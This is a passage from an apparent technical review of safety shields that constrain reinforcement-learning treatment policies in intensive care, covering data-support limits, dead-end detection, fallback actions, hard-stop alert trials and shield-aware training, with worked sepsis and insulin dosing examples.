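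A higher threshold makes it less likely that a treatment will look safe by luck. If a treatment's true death rate is 20%, six records will show no deaths about 26% of the time, but 21 records will show none only about 1% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues raised τ from the AI Clinician's 5 to 20 for this kind of reason. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Trajectory Inspection* that small samples may explain why a learned sepsis policy preferred high vasopressor doses. But a higher threshold also removes options. In the example, τ = 50 leaves no way to give a vasopressor.

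Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) report in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* that ICU-Sepsis, with τ at 20, allows 2,238 of its 17,825 state-treatment pairs, or about three treatments per state. They also found that a policy imitating the recorded clinicians would choose at least one forbidden treatment in 47.6% of hospital stays. A stay has about nine decisions, so roughly 7% of the policy's decisions would be forbidden. Each forbidden treatment is rare, but together they are common enough that a shield with this limit would interfere with ordinary care in nearly half of all stays.

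The limit restricts treatment most for unusual patients. If the records contain only 30 decisions for a state, a treatment that clinicians chose 12 times is common practice there but still fails a threshold of 20. Choudhary and colleagues removed the states in which no treatment passed. That is reasonable in a simulator, but a hospital still has to treat patients in those states.

### A boundary around the records

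Counting doesn't work when doses are exact numbers, because almost no combination of patient and dose occurs twice. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, instead measure how many records lie close to a given combination. They used 18,923 intensive care stays and described each decision with 15 numbers: 13 patient features, the fluid volume and the vasopressor dose. For a combination x, the software estimates the density of the N records around it:

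$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K(x-x_i)$$

The function K is large when record x_i is close to x and almost zero when it is far away. The software then sets a density threshold so that a chosen share of the real records falls below it. If that share is 5%, one in twenty of the clinicians' own decisions counts as unfamiliar. The researchers call this test the *guardian*.

The guardian restricts the policy during training but does not block recommendations at run time. The policy learns to improve patients' organ failure scores under three constraints. One limits how often it leaves the boundary, and the other two limit how often oxygen saturation falls below 92% and urine output falls below 0.5 mL/kg/hour. All three limit an average total rather than each decision, so a hospital that wanted a hard limit would also have to run the guardian on every recommendation.

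The paper's guarantee is that the trained policy stays within the region the data support for H steps, with probability at least 1 − δ − β. Here δ is the chance that the program learned the boundary wrongly, and β is the accepted risk of crossing it. The number of records this requires, as printed, is

$$N>\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2(\alpha_c-\alpha)}}$$

where α_c − α is a margin between two error rates. With δ at 0.05 and a margin of 0.01, 13 records would be enough, which is hard to believe for a boundary in 15 dimensions. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual tool for such proofs, has the square on the margin instead of on N and would require about 15,000. The printed formula is therefore probably wrong. The proof also covers a boundary made from polynomials, whereas the experiments used the density estimate.

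The results show what the guardian adds to the two physiological constraints:

| | Agreement with clinicians | Average change in fluid between decisions (mL) | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 648 | 6.32% |
| Policy with physiological constraints only | 0.004% | 49,200 | None reported |
| Policy with constraints and guardian | 54.9% | 647 | 1.38% |

Without the guardian, the policy changed the fluid dose by an average of almost 50 liters from one decision to the next. The guardian prevented such absurd treatment, but a simple maximum dose would have too.

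The mortality estimate is much weaker evidence. It comes from simulated patients, and the program took each patient's next state from the most similar cases in the records. The policy had also trained in a simulator of this kind, so it may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. For two algorithms that learned directly from the records, estimated mortality rose with the guardian added, from 4.9% to 5.5% for one and from 4.8% to 5.2% for the other.

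A more basic problem is that the 13 patient features do not include blood pressure. Clinicians give high vasopressor doses to patients with very low blood pressure. Because the guardian compares patients only on the 13 features, a patient with a MAP of 100 who resembled them in those features would be inside the boundary for the same dose. A one-line rule about MAP would rule out that dose.

### Treatments that lead to dead ends

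Records also show which patients died. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) tests a direct way to use such information in a toy environment. The shield stores each catastrophic action in a table and never allows it again in the same state. The method assumes that someone can identify the catastrophic action, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult. For example, if a patient dies on Thursday, a mistake on Tuesday may have already made death unavoidable, regardless of Thursday's dose.

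Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, look for the earlier mistake. They define a *medical dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their data came from 19,611 sepsis patients, of whom 1,881 died. They trained a neural network with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The resulting value, Q_D(s, a), is between −1 and 0. Without the minus sign, it is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a, assuming the best possible treatment from then on. The researchers prove that a policy avoids dead-ends in proportion to their risk if it obeys

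$$\pi(s,a)\ \le\ 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment a in state s. Suppose that a treatment has a 70% chance of leading to a dead-end, a 5% chance of causing immediate death, and a 5% chance of being followed by death later despite the best care. Then Q_D is −0.8, and the policy may choose the treatment at most 20% of the time.

This bound is a strange safety limit. It still lets a policy choose, up to 20% of the time, a treatment with an 80% risk of death. A policy that always gives the same treatment in a given state, like the AI Clinician, chooses it with probability 1, which the bound permits only if the risk of death is zero. For the sickest patients, the bound can be impossible to satisfy. If each of the 25 treatments carries a 97% risk, the permitted probabilities add up to only 25 × 3% = 75%, but a policy's probabilities must add up to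 100%.

In practice, Fatemi and colleagues use a second network to estimate the best achievable chance of recovery. They red-flag a treatment if its Q_D is at or below −0.25 and its estimated chance of recovery is at or below 0.75. They flag a state if the median values over all 25 treatments are at or below the same thresholds. A true dead-end would have a Q_D of −1, so a red flag indicates high risk, not certain death.

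Fatemi and colleagues tested the flags on 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. Up to 48 hours before death, the program classed 2.7% of the patients who died as already in a dead-end, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. At 24 hours before death, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. If the 48-hour rates apply to the whole test group, the program would have classed about 8 patients who died and 5 who survived as beyond saving, so more than a third of those it classed this way survived. The researchers warn against using the flags to deny anyone treatment.

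*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) makes the method more cautious by replacing the average outcome with the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. If a treatment carries a 5% risk of death, half of the patients in the worst tenth die. The bound then falls from 95% to 50%, and it reaches zero at a risk of 10%. Since 13.5% of the 6,188 patients in the study died, applying the bound literally would leave many patients without any permitted treatment. This version also relies on adjustable thresholds.

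Killian and colleagues' method gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average. It was also better at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, with an area under the curve of 0.79 compared with 0.66 for the original method (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Besides using a worst-case estimate, the method lowered the estimated values of treatments with little support in the data. This second change explains some of the improvement, since adding it alone to the original method raised the score to 0.77. Greater caution also means more flags for patients who would have survived.

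These scores measure how well the program predicts death, not whether a flagged treatment caused it. Fatemi and colleagues found that fluid and vasopressor doses rose sharply four to eight hours before the first flag, and suggest that treatment choices may have helped push patients into dead-ends. But clinicians also raise doses because a patient is deteriorating. The researchers reply that survivors and non-survivors looked very similar before that point, in both organ failure scores and estimated values. That makes a large difference in severity less likely, but the groups could still have differed in ways nobody recorded.

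The definition of death causes another problem because it includes cases in which clinicians disconnected life support or a patient asked to stop treatment. If clinicians often stop a vasopressor before these deaths, the program may learn that stopping the drug is deadly. A shield built on its estimates could then block a safe attempt to reduce the dose in a recovering patient.

### Building a worst-case shield from a fixed dataset

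None of these methods directly accounts for how uncertain an estimated risk is. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this by extending the probabilistic shields of the previous section. Their method needs a dataset, a list of unsafe states and target states, and knowledge of which transitions are possible. It does not need the transition probabilities. For each transition, the software estimates a probability from the counts and puts a margin around it:

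$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

N is the number of times the action occurs in that state, and δ_T is the accepted chance that this particular interval is wrong. The software then calculates the risk of reaching an unsafe state before a target state, using the most harmful probabilities within the intervals and assuming that the safest actions follow. The shield allows an action only if this worst-case risk is below a threshold θ, which was 20% in three of the four test problems. The true risk of every allowed action is then at most θ with high probability (at least 90% in the experiments).

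The guarantee needs a lot of data because all the intervals have to be correct at the same time. Suppose a table is the size of ICU-Sepsis and each pair of state and treatment has 20 possible next states. For 90% confidence in the whole table, a treatment with 21 records gets a margin of about 0.61. If 5% of those patients died at the next step, the shield would have to allow for a death rate of 66%. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take more than 3,000 records for that treatment in that state. Alif and colleagues also found that valid bounds were too wide on a simplified sepsis simulator. With 2,000 to 10,000 simulated hospital stays, the bounds covered 94% of the possible range of outcomes and could not rank any two policies.

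Galesloot and colleagues tested their shield on four non-medical problems, including a boat above a waterfall and a simplified Pac-Man game. They combined it with a training method that, unlike a simple frequency limit, has the new policy choose an action with too few records as often as the original decision-makers did. If clinicians gave such a treatment 2% of the time, the new policy would too, unless the shield removed it as unsafe.

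The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the Pac-Man game, the worst 10 of 1,000 runs with the shield did better than the average run without it, at every dataset size. When the task was to cross a frozen lake, policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal, much like a treatment policy that avoids every risky drug and leaves the patient untreated. In some of the problems, applying the shield to the original policy gave worse results as the dataset grew, because the intervals narrowed and more actions passed the same threshold.

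Like the probabilistic shield in the previous section, this one makes an exception for states where no action meets the threshold, and the guarantee does not cover those states.

### Confounding produces wrong limits

More records make an estimate more precise, but they do not correct for the reasons behind clinicians' choices. Suppose that a program puts 1,000 patients in the same state, although half are sicker in a way that the doctors could see and the record does not show. A high dose lowers the death rate in both halves, and doctors give it mostly to the sicker patients:

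| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 200 of 400 died (50%) | 60 of 100 died (60%) |
| Less sick patients | 4 of 50 died (8%) | 45 of 450 died (10%) |
| All patients, as the program sees them | 204 of 450 died (45%) | 105 of 550 died (19%) |

The high dose seems more than twice as deadly, although it helps everyone. A shield that blocked treatments with an estimated risk above 30% would forbid it. Ten times as many records would only narrow the uncertainty around the same wrong estimate. Conversely, if doctors give a harmful drug only to patients strong enough to tolerate it, the drug will look safe for everyone. *medR* (2026) describes the underlying problem in intensive care, where a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care.

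The size of the effect depends on which patient information is missing. Alif and colleagues built benchmarks from a sepsis simulator whose true behavior they knew, then checked the policy comparisons that counted as settled under their bounds. With full information, 7.5% of these comparisons were wrong. Hiding whether patients had diabetes raised the figure to 43.7%, but hiding both diabetes and glucose raised it only to 9.8%. No one can run this check on hospital records, because the true effects of the treatments are unknown.

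Records can also contain too little variation in treatment to show its effect. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* tested whether treatment information helped models predict changes in the severity of sepsis patients' illness. The information did not help significantly, possibly because clinicians treat similar patients in similar ways. If so, the records provide little evidence for setting a limit based on estimated harm.

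### Common practice and safe practice

The main objection to all these limits is that how often clinicians used a treatment is not a reliable guide to its safety. In the Boston records discussed earlier, clinicians often gave the maximum fluid dose to patients who already had too much fluid, and often left very low blood pressure untreated. A frequency limit would permit both choices because they were common, so if they were errors, the learned policy could repeat them.

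The limit can also block improvements. ICU-Sepsis uses records from 2001 to 2012, so a shield built from them would restrict a policy to treatments common in that period. Alif and colleagues state that an unsupported action is one clinicians rarely took, not necessarily an unsafe one.

The reply is that outside the records, the program has no basis for estimating any benefit. Alif and colleagues demonstrated this by changing only what ICU-Sepsis assumes about treatments below the minimum count:

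| Policy | Survival if rare treatments always kill | Survival if they match the average allowed treatment | Survival if they always cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the clinicians | 42% | 78% | 89% |
| Random choice | 1% | 78% | Almost 100% |

The extreme assumptions are unrealistic, but all three assumptions fit the allowed part of the records equally well. When Alif and colleagues compared pairs of policies in which at least one used rare treatments, the data alone showed which was better in only 6.6% of cases. A policy that recommends a rare treatment because its estimated value is high therefore relies mostly on an assumption.

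The objection and the reply are both right, but they apply to different decisions. A lack of records is a good reason to stop a program from recommending a treatment by itself, but a poor reason to stop a doctor, who may know about a trial or see something in the patient that the data leave out. People can add a rare treatment to the allowed set by hand if good evidence from outside the records supports it. Errors that many clinicians share need a separate check, because a limit learned from clinicians' decisions will tend to approve whatever they commonly did. Hand-written rules, such as the one against giving more fluid to patients who already have too much, can block those errors however often they appear in the data.

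## What happens after an action is blocked

A hand-written rule can stop a policy from giving more fluid to a patient who already has too much, but the patient still needs some treatment for the next few hours. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) notes that control software usually counts "taking no action" as one of the available actions. Likewise, if a shield blocks a vasopressor dose and the system delivers nothing instead, that counts as a dose of zero.

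If blocking an action stops a drug, the danger depends on the drug. In septic shock, fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, and more than 40% of patients die in the hospital, according to Habli and colleagues. Suddenly stopping a vasopressor could be fatal, and the AI Clinician's rules list leaving very low blood pressure untreated as hazard A. An insulin pump can usually pause for half an hour without harm, but someone with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for many hours. The designer therefore has to choose the fallback action as carefully as the limit.

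### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues sort methods for handling forbidden actions into three groups. In their notation, φ(s, a) is 1 if the shield permits action a in state s, and 0 otherwise.

*Masking* removes the forbidden actions before the policy chooses. The software sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 1:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\ \text{permitted}}\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

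The forecasting shield for diabetes is a softer version of this, because its finite penalty leaves risky doses some probability.

*Replacement* lets the policy choose freely and then swaps a forbidden action for a fallback, ψ(s):

$$a^{\varphi}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if }\varphi(s,a)=1\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The fallback action depends on the patient's state but not on which action was blocked. It can be a random permitted action or one chosen by a prewritten failsafe rule.

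*Projection* swaps the forbidden action for the permitted action closest to it:

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\varphi(s,\hat a)=1$$

For a single drug, the distance can simply be the difference between the two doses.

Some systems combine these methods. In Alshiekh and colleagues' system, the policy can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If no action on the list is safe, the shield picks a safe action at random.

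### One blocked increase, three doses

Suppose a patient has a MAP of 97 mmHg while receiving norepinephrine at 0.30 micrograms/kg/min. The policy recommends raising the dose to 0.786, the top level in Jia and colleagues' dose grid. The AI Clinician's rule B forbids doses above 0.65 when MAP is above 95, so the shield blocks the increase.

The policy had assigned a probability of 60% to the blocked dose, 20% to a dose of 0.135, and the remaining 20% to the other three levels combined. Masking raises the probability of 0.135 to 50%, which makes it the most likely dose. In this example, the replacement rule leaves the current dose unchanged, and the projection can choose any exact dose.

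| Method | How the system chooses | Dose delivered (micrograms/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The policy's most probable permitted dose | 0.135 |
| Replacement | The current dose | 0.30 |
| Projection | The permitted dose closest to 0.786 | 0.65 |

All three doses comply with rule B, but the largest is almost five times the smallest. The patient's blood pressure is already far above the usual target of 65, so a clinician would probably lower the dose. Only masking lowers it, and only because the policy happened to rank a low dose second. If the policy had recommended the top dose because it grouped this patient with people in severe shock, its second choice would probably have been a treatment for severe shock too.

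Projection more than doubles the dose for a patient whose blood pressure is already too high. Rule B allows this because it limits the size of the dose but does not forbid an increase.

### The nearest permitted dose

Projection makes sense when the policy is roughly right and has gone slightly over a limit. However, the new dose usually lies exactly on the limit, with no room for error. In the simplified insulin example from earlier, a patient with a glucose of 160 mg/dL and no active insulin could safely receive 2.25 units. If the policy proposes 3 units, projection gives 2.25, and the model predicts that glucose will settle at exactly 70. If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 45 mg/dL instead of the assumed 40, glucose will fall to 59.

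In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, moving an action to the edge of the permitted set often left few permitted actions at the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row could shrink the set quickly. Small numerical errors sometimes left the software unable to find any permitted action, so the system also needed a failsafe. The researchers suggest aiming for a point some distance inside the limit. They also cite Fisac and colleagues, who argue that in uncertain real conditions, moving as far as possible from the unsafe states works better than projection. That advice suits only hazards on one side. The insulin dose furthest from causing low glucose is zero, which can cause dangerously high glucose.

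Projection can also produce a treatment that satisfies a rule but defeats its purpose. Suppose a patient's MAP is 50 and the policy recommends no vasopressor and no fluid. Rule A forbids this but permits any vasopressor dose above zero. The nearest permitted treatment is therefore a trace of vasopressor, perhaps 0.001 micrograms/kg/min, which would leave the patient practically untreated. The rule needs a minimum effective dose before projection can be useful.

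With two drugs, the nearest treatment also depends on how the designer compares their doses. The designer has to decide whether an extra 0.1 micrograms/kg/min of vasopressor is a larger or smaller change than an extra 100 mL/hour of fluid. The two doses have no natural common scale, and a different choice could give the patient a different drug.

### A comparison on control tasks

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on two standard control problems, balancing a pole upright and holding a simulated drone steady. They combined each method with five learning algorithms and trained each combination from ten random starting points. None of the methods allowed a safety violation, while unprotected policies were still committing them at the end of training. On the drone task, where the differences were clearer, replacement had the highest average reward and relied on the safety check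 least.

This is weak evidence about which method to use for patients. The researchers knew the equations of motion and the largest possible disturbance, which nobody knows for a patient in shock. They also trained each policy with its protection in place, so the results don't show which method works best when added to a policy that has already been trained. In the main comparison, replacement meant drawing a permitted action at random, which may help a program explore during training but isn't how any hospital would choose a norepinephrine dose.

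A failsafe rule is the more realistic option for medicine, and it also did well when combined with a penalty during training. In a cited study of energy systems, a failsafe outperformed random replacement.

### When no dose satisfies every rule

The AI Clinician's four rules always leave at least one action to recommend, but adding another sensible limit can leave none. Suppose a patient is receiving 0.90 micrograms/kg/min of norepinephrine when MAP rises to 97. Rule B requires a dose of 0.65 or less, but a limit of 0.1 on the change per decision requires at least 0.80, so no dose satisfies both.

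One solution is to rank the rules. The software first finds the doses that break the most important rule least, then chooses the one among them that breaks the next rule least. If the limit on change comes first, the patient receives 0.80. If rule B comes first, the patient receives 0.65, a sudden drop of 0.25. Ranking avoids converting millimeters of mercury into micrograms, but even the smallest violation of the first rule outweighs any violation of the second.

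Neither order works very well here. Because decisions are made every four hours, putting the limit on change first would leave the dose above 0.65 for eight hours. Putting rule B first risks a collapse in blood pressure. A nurse could avoid both problems by lowering the dose in small steps over an hour while watching the monitor. The conflict comes largely from the four-hour interval, so it would be better to rewrite the rules, for example to require a gradual reduction at a stated rate when MAP is high and the dose is above 0.65.

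Every available action can also exceed a shield's limit on estimated risk. The probabilistic shields described earlier then permit the safest action and any other whose risk is within a set tolerance of it. Galesloot and colleagues used tolerances of 1 to 5 percentage points in their tests. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) always compares actions with the safest one available, partly because a fixed threshold can become too restrictive. This kind of comparison always permits at least one action, but it puts no fixed limit on that action's risk, which depends on the patient's condition.

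Suppose three treatments for a patient in septic shock carry a 40%, 43% and 60% risk of death. A 5% threshold would forbid all of them. Allowing any treatment within 5 percentage points of the lowest risk would permit the first two, which is sensible because the patient needs treatment even though none is safe. But estimates from hospital records are rarely precise enough to separate 40% from 43%, and confounding could reverse their order. The system should also flag the exception to the clinician, who may otherwise assume that the recommended treatment met the normal safety limit.

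### When the fallback is unsafe

Leaving the dose unchanged can be unsafe because the current dose may be the problem. For the patient receiving 0.90 with a MAP of 97, keeping the same dose would break rule B. Some engineering systems instead continue the last plan that passed the safety check until they can compute a new one. This works when the old plan covered everything that could happen next, but a plan made before a patient started bleeding probably did not cover the bleeding.

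The system can also fall back on what clinicians usually did. The training method that Galesloot and colleagues built on does this for actions with few records, and assumes that the original decision-makers were safe. Galesloot and colleagues drop that assumption and apply the shield to the fallback too, removing its forbidden actions and dividing their probability equally among the permitted ones.

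Dividing a blocked action's probability equally among the remaining actions could be dangerous for drug doses. Suppose that clinicians gave no treatment in 48% of cases and the highest dose of both drugs in 0.1%. If the shield forbids no treatment, each of the other 24 actions gains 2 percentage points. The probability of the highest doses rises from 0.1% to 2.1%, so a rule against undertreatment would make them 21 times as likely. Masking, which scales up the remaining probabilities proportionally, would raise it only to about 0.2%.

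*Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (2020) says that engineers typically design backup controllers without considering performance. That may be acceptable for a drone that only has to stay in the air until someone takes over. But a patient may spend hours on the backup controller, so the treatment it gives has to be reasonable as well as allowed by the rules.

### Switching back and forth

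A shield can also switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback, which engineers call *chattering*. Suppose MAP is 96 and rule B blocks a dose of 0.786, so the patient stays on 0.30. MAP drifts down to 94, the rule no longer applies, and the system delivers 0.786. Blood pressure rises within minutes, and at the next decision the shield blocks the high dose again. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) shows that an outside disturbance can make a simple switching rule chatter as fast as the disturbance changes direction. A noisy blood pressure reading could have the same effect.

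*Adaptive Control* (2024) describes two usual remedies for frequent switching. One is a minimum time between switches, and the other is *hysteresis*, which requires a clear improvement before the system switches. For example, the shield could start blocking high doses when MAP rises above 95 and continue until MAP falls below 88.

A waiting time should delay only the return to the policy, not the block. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) takes this approach, letting a data-driven controller resume only after the risk has been acceptable for a set number of seconds. Waiting keeps the patient on the fallback longer, so the fallback's quality matters more.

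A third remedy, from the 2013 paper, is to change gradually between the two forms of control. The system could use the fallback dose when MAP is 95 or higher, the policy's dose when it is 85 or lower, and a mixture of the two in between. At a MAP of 90, the patient would receive the average of 0.30 and 0.786, or about 0.54. A small change in pressure would then cause only a small change in dose.

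### Handing over to a clinician

When the rules conflict or no fallback is acceptable, the system can ask a clinician to decide. This is straightforward if the system only gives advice, because the clinician makes the decision anyway. The screen can show the blocked dose, the rule it broke and the measurement that triggered the rule, which may help the clinician notice, for example, that a pressure sensor has slipped.

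When a device acts alone, handing control to a person takes time. The person who has to respond to an insulin pump's alarm may be asleep, and until they respond, the pump must either deliver some insulin or none. The designer must therefore decide what the pump does in the first minute after the alarm and what it does if nobody has answered after an hour.

### A trial that stopped because of false blocks

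Even a well-designed fallback does not help if the shield should not have blocked the treatment. Some shields are more likely than others to block treatments unnecessarily. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* describes an optimistic shield, which follows the policy until its accumulated risk passes a limit, and a pessimistic one, which intervenes until the policy has accumulated enough safety. In the paper's example, with a risk limit of 20%, the optimistic shield permits a choice that the pessimistic one blocks. Deciding whether wrongly blocking or wrongly allowing a treatment is worse for patients requires evidence about how false blocks affect them.

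The best clinical evidence comes from a randomized trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Taking both greatly increases the risk of bleeding. Hospital software already warned about such combinations, but doctors saw so many warnings that they tended to ignore them. Strom's team therefore built what they called a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, the health system where the trial took place, it blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

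The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the new block or to standard practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The desired response was not reordering the drug within 10 minutes of the alert.

| | Nearly hard stop | Standard practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients with a reported treatment delay | 4 | – |

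The hospital's review board ended the trial after about six months because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients, two of them waiting for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. None of them was harmed. The board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so clearly effective that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

At the control group's rate, the 194 alerts would have produced about 26 desired responses, so the block added about 85. There was roughly one known delay for every 21 additional orders it stopped. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many of those orders would have caused bleeding, which the count of desired responses does not measure. A doctor who gave up on a drug the patient needed would also have counted as a success. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 of its patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for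 good reason, as with some HIV patients.

The trial tested blocks on orders from people. A doctor may know something about the patient that isn't in the record, whereas a policy uses only the recorded state. Blocks on a policy may therefore be right more often, but the trial didn't test this. If a policy only gives advice, the doctor can still order the blocked dose, so the main loss from a false block is a useful suggestion. If the policy controls a pump, a false block directly delays treatment, possibly without anyone noticing.

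### Later evidence on hard and soft stops

Later studies don't all define "hard stop" the same way. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* defines a soft stop as a prompt that a clinician can override, with or without a written reason, and a hard stop as one that blocks the order. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* also applies the term "hard stop" to stops that let an order proceed after a call to a pharmacist or specialist. A finding that hard stops work may therefore come from a system that people could get around.

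A recent comparison favors the hard stop. Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts*, studied tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhea, at a 652-bed hospital. Of 89 patients with positive tests, 35 had recently taken laxatives, which also cause diarrhea. The hospital first introduced a soft stop, and for six months a physician contacted everyone who ignored it. The standardized infection rate did not change with the soft stop, but fell after the hospital replaced it with a hard stop.

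Counting reported infections favored the hard stop, because a hospital reports an infection only after a positive test, and the hard stop prevented tests. The study did not report how many real infections doctors found late. The hard stop also blocked a test rather than a treatment, and missing a test for a day is usually less serious than missing a vasopressor for an hour.

The broader evidence on medication alerts is mixed. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, covers 33 publications and finds moderate evidence that ordering systems with these alerts reduce medication errors, but weaker evidence that they prevent harm to patients. Most studies measured either benefits or unintended effects, but not both, so the net benefit is hard to estimate.

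*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a review in which clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study at a single center, suggests that the reason is poorly targeted alerts rather than careless doctors. Most of the alerts did not fit the patient's clinical situation, and the physicians' responses were mostly appropriate. Turning those alerts into hard stops would have blocked many good decisions.

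Hard stops also seem more acceptable when they are rare. One study in a review of hard stops, covered by TechTarget, attributed clinicians' acceptance to how rarely the blocks appeared. The forecasting shield for diabetes triggered at about 30% of decisions, which would be too often for nurses to tolerate if each block interrupted them.

### Limits that a clinician can override

A limit can be absolute for the policy, regardless of expected benefit, and still allow a clinician who has information missing from the record to override it by giving a reason. For instance, a clinician could record that a patient with a brain injury needs a high blood pressure. The shield would then use a higher threshold for that patient, so the clinician would not have to repeat the explanation every four hours.

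The reasons would also help designers improve the rules. If 40 clinicians override rule B in a month and 30 of them mention brain injury, the rule probably needs an exception. How useful the reasons are depends on how the software collects them. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert for high blood pressure in kidney disease that required users to choose a justification from a list, with options such as repeating the measurement or ordering a different dose. Users could also choose "other" without explaining, and designers would learn very little from that answer.

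Clinicians may override blocks by habit if doing so is too easy, but making it too hard delays treatment, as happened in Philadelphia. After the trial, the hospitals kept their standard practice, a middle course in which a pharmacist calls when a clinician orders both drugs. In the trial, this practice had led to the desired response for only 13.5% of alerts. For a vasopressor, even a phone call may take too long, so the system should let the clinician start treatment immediately and prompt for the reason afterward. A limit with no override is easier to defend for doses that can only be mistakes, such as one ten times higher than any patient has ever needed.

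## How training with a shield changes the policy underneath

A shield changes the treatment a patient receives, but it does not by itself improve the policy. A policy trained with the shield in place may never have had a reason to avoid the blocked doses, so the two can perform well together even when the policy alone would be dangerous. If a clinician then overrides a block or raises a threshold for one patient, that patient can receive the treatment the policy itself recommended.

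### Why the policy keeps proposing a blocked dose

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep an estimate of each action value and correct it after every step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracket contains the difference between the result and the previous estimate, and α sets how far the estimate moves. The program updates the estimate only for actions it has tried. If the shield blocks a dose every time, the estimate for that dose stays at its initial value.

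Suppose that all values start at zero. In severe shock, training lowers the values of the permitted doses to between −40 and −10, because many of these patients die. The blocked dose is never given, so its value stays at 0, the highest of all, and the policy proposes it whenever a patient reaches that state. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) warn in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that blocked actions are very likely to be part of the final policy for this reason. A neural network has no fixed starting value for each dose. It extrapolates the blocked dose's value from the doses and patients it has data on, so its estimate could be too high or too low.

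In offline learning, hospital records include doses that a shield would block, so there is some evidence about them, however confounded. The problem is instead that the term max Q(s′, a′) is calculated as if the policy could choose any dose at the next decision. The policy might recommend little fluid now because the estimated value of that choice includes the benefit of a large vasopressor dose four hours later. If the shield then blocks that dose, the patient has had little fluid and doesn't get the large vasopressor dose either. Taking the maximum over only the permitted doses would fix this, provided that the shield in use has the same limits as the one assumed in training. If the shield replaces blocked doses with a set fallback, the calculation should use the value of that fallback.

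### Which dose gets the credit

When a shield replaces a dose during training, the program must credit the result to either the proposed dose or the delivered one. Suppose the policy proposes norepinephrine at 0.786 micrograms/kg/min, the shield delivers 0.30, and the patient recovers, for a total reward of 60.

| What the program updates | Value of 0.786 | Value of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| The delivered dose | Unchanged | Moves toward 60 |
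| The proposed dose | Moves toward 60 | Unchanged |
| The delivered dose, with a penalty for the proposed one | Falls | Moves toward 60 |

Crediting the delivered dose keeps the values based on the drug's effects. The policy learns that 0.30 worked but nothing about 0.786. This option also doesn't suit algorithms that assume the policy itself chose the action they learn from.

Crediting the outcome to the proposed dose is simpler, since the program can treat the shield as part of the patient. But the policy then learns that proposing 0.786 leads to recovery, which is true only while the shield replaces it with 0.30. If the hospital loosens the limit, a patient will receive 0.786 because patients recovered on a much smaller dose.

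Adding a penalty for proposing a blocked dose can train the policy to stop proposing it. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty and on whether the shield was right to block the dose.

### Four policies that looked equally good

The clearest measurements of this effect come from Könighofer and colleagues, who trained policies to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own color before the opponent finishes its own, or by cutting the opponent off so that it crashes. For each possible turn at a crossing, the shield calculates the lowest achievable risk of a collision over up to 15 steps. It blocks turns whose risk is above a threshold, but if every turn is above it, the shield allows only the safest one.

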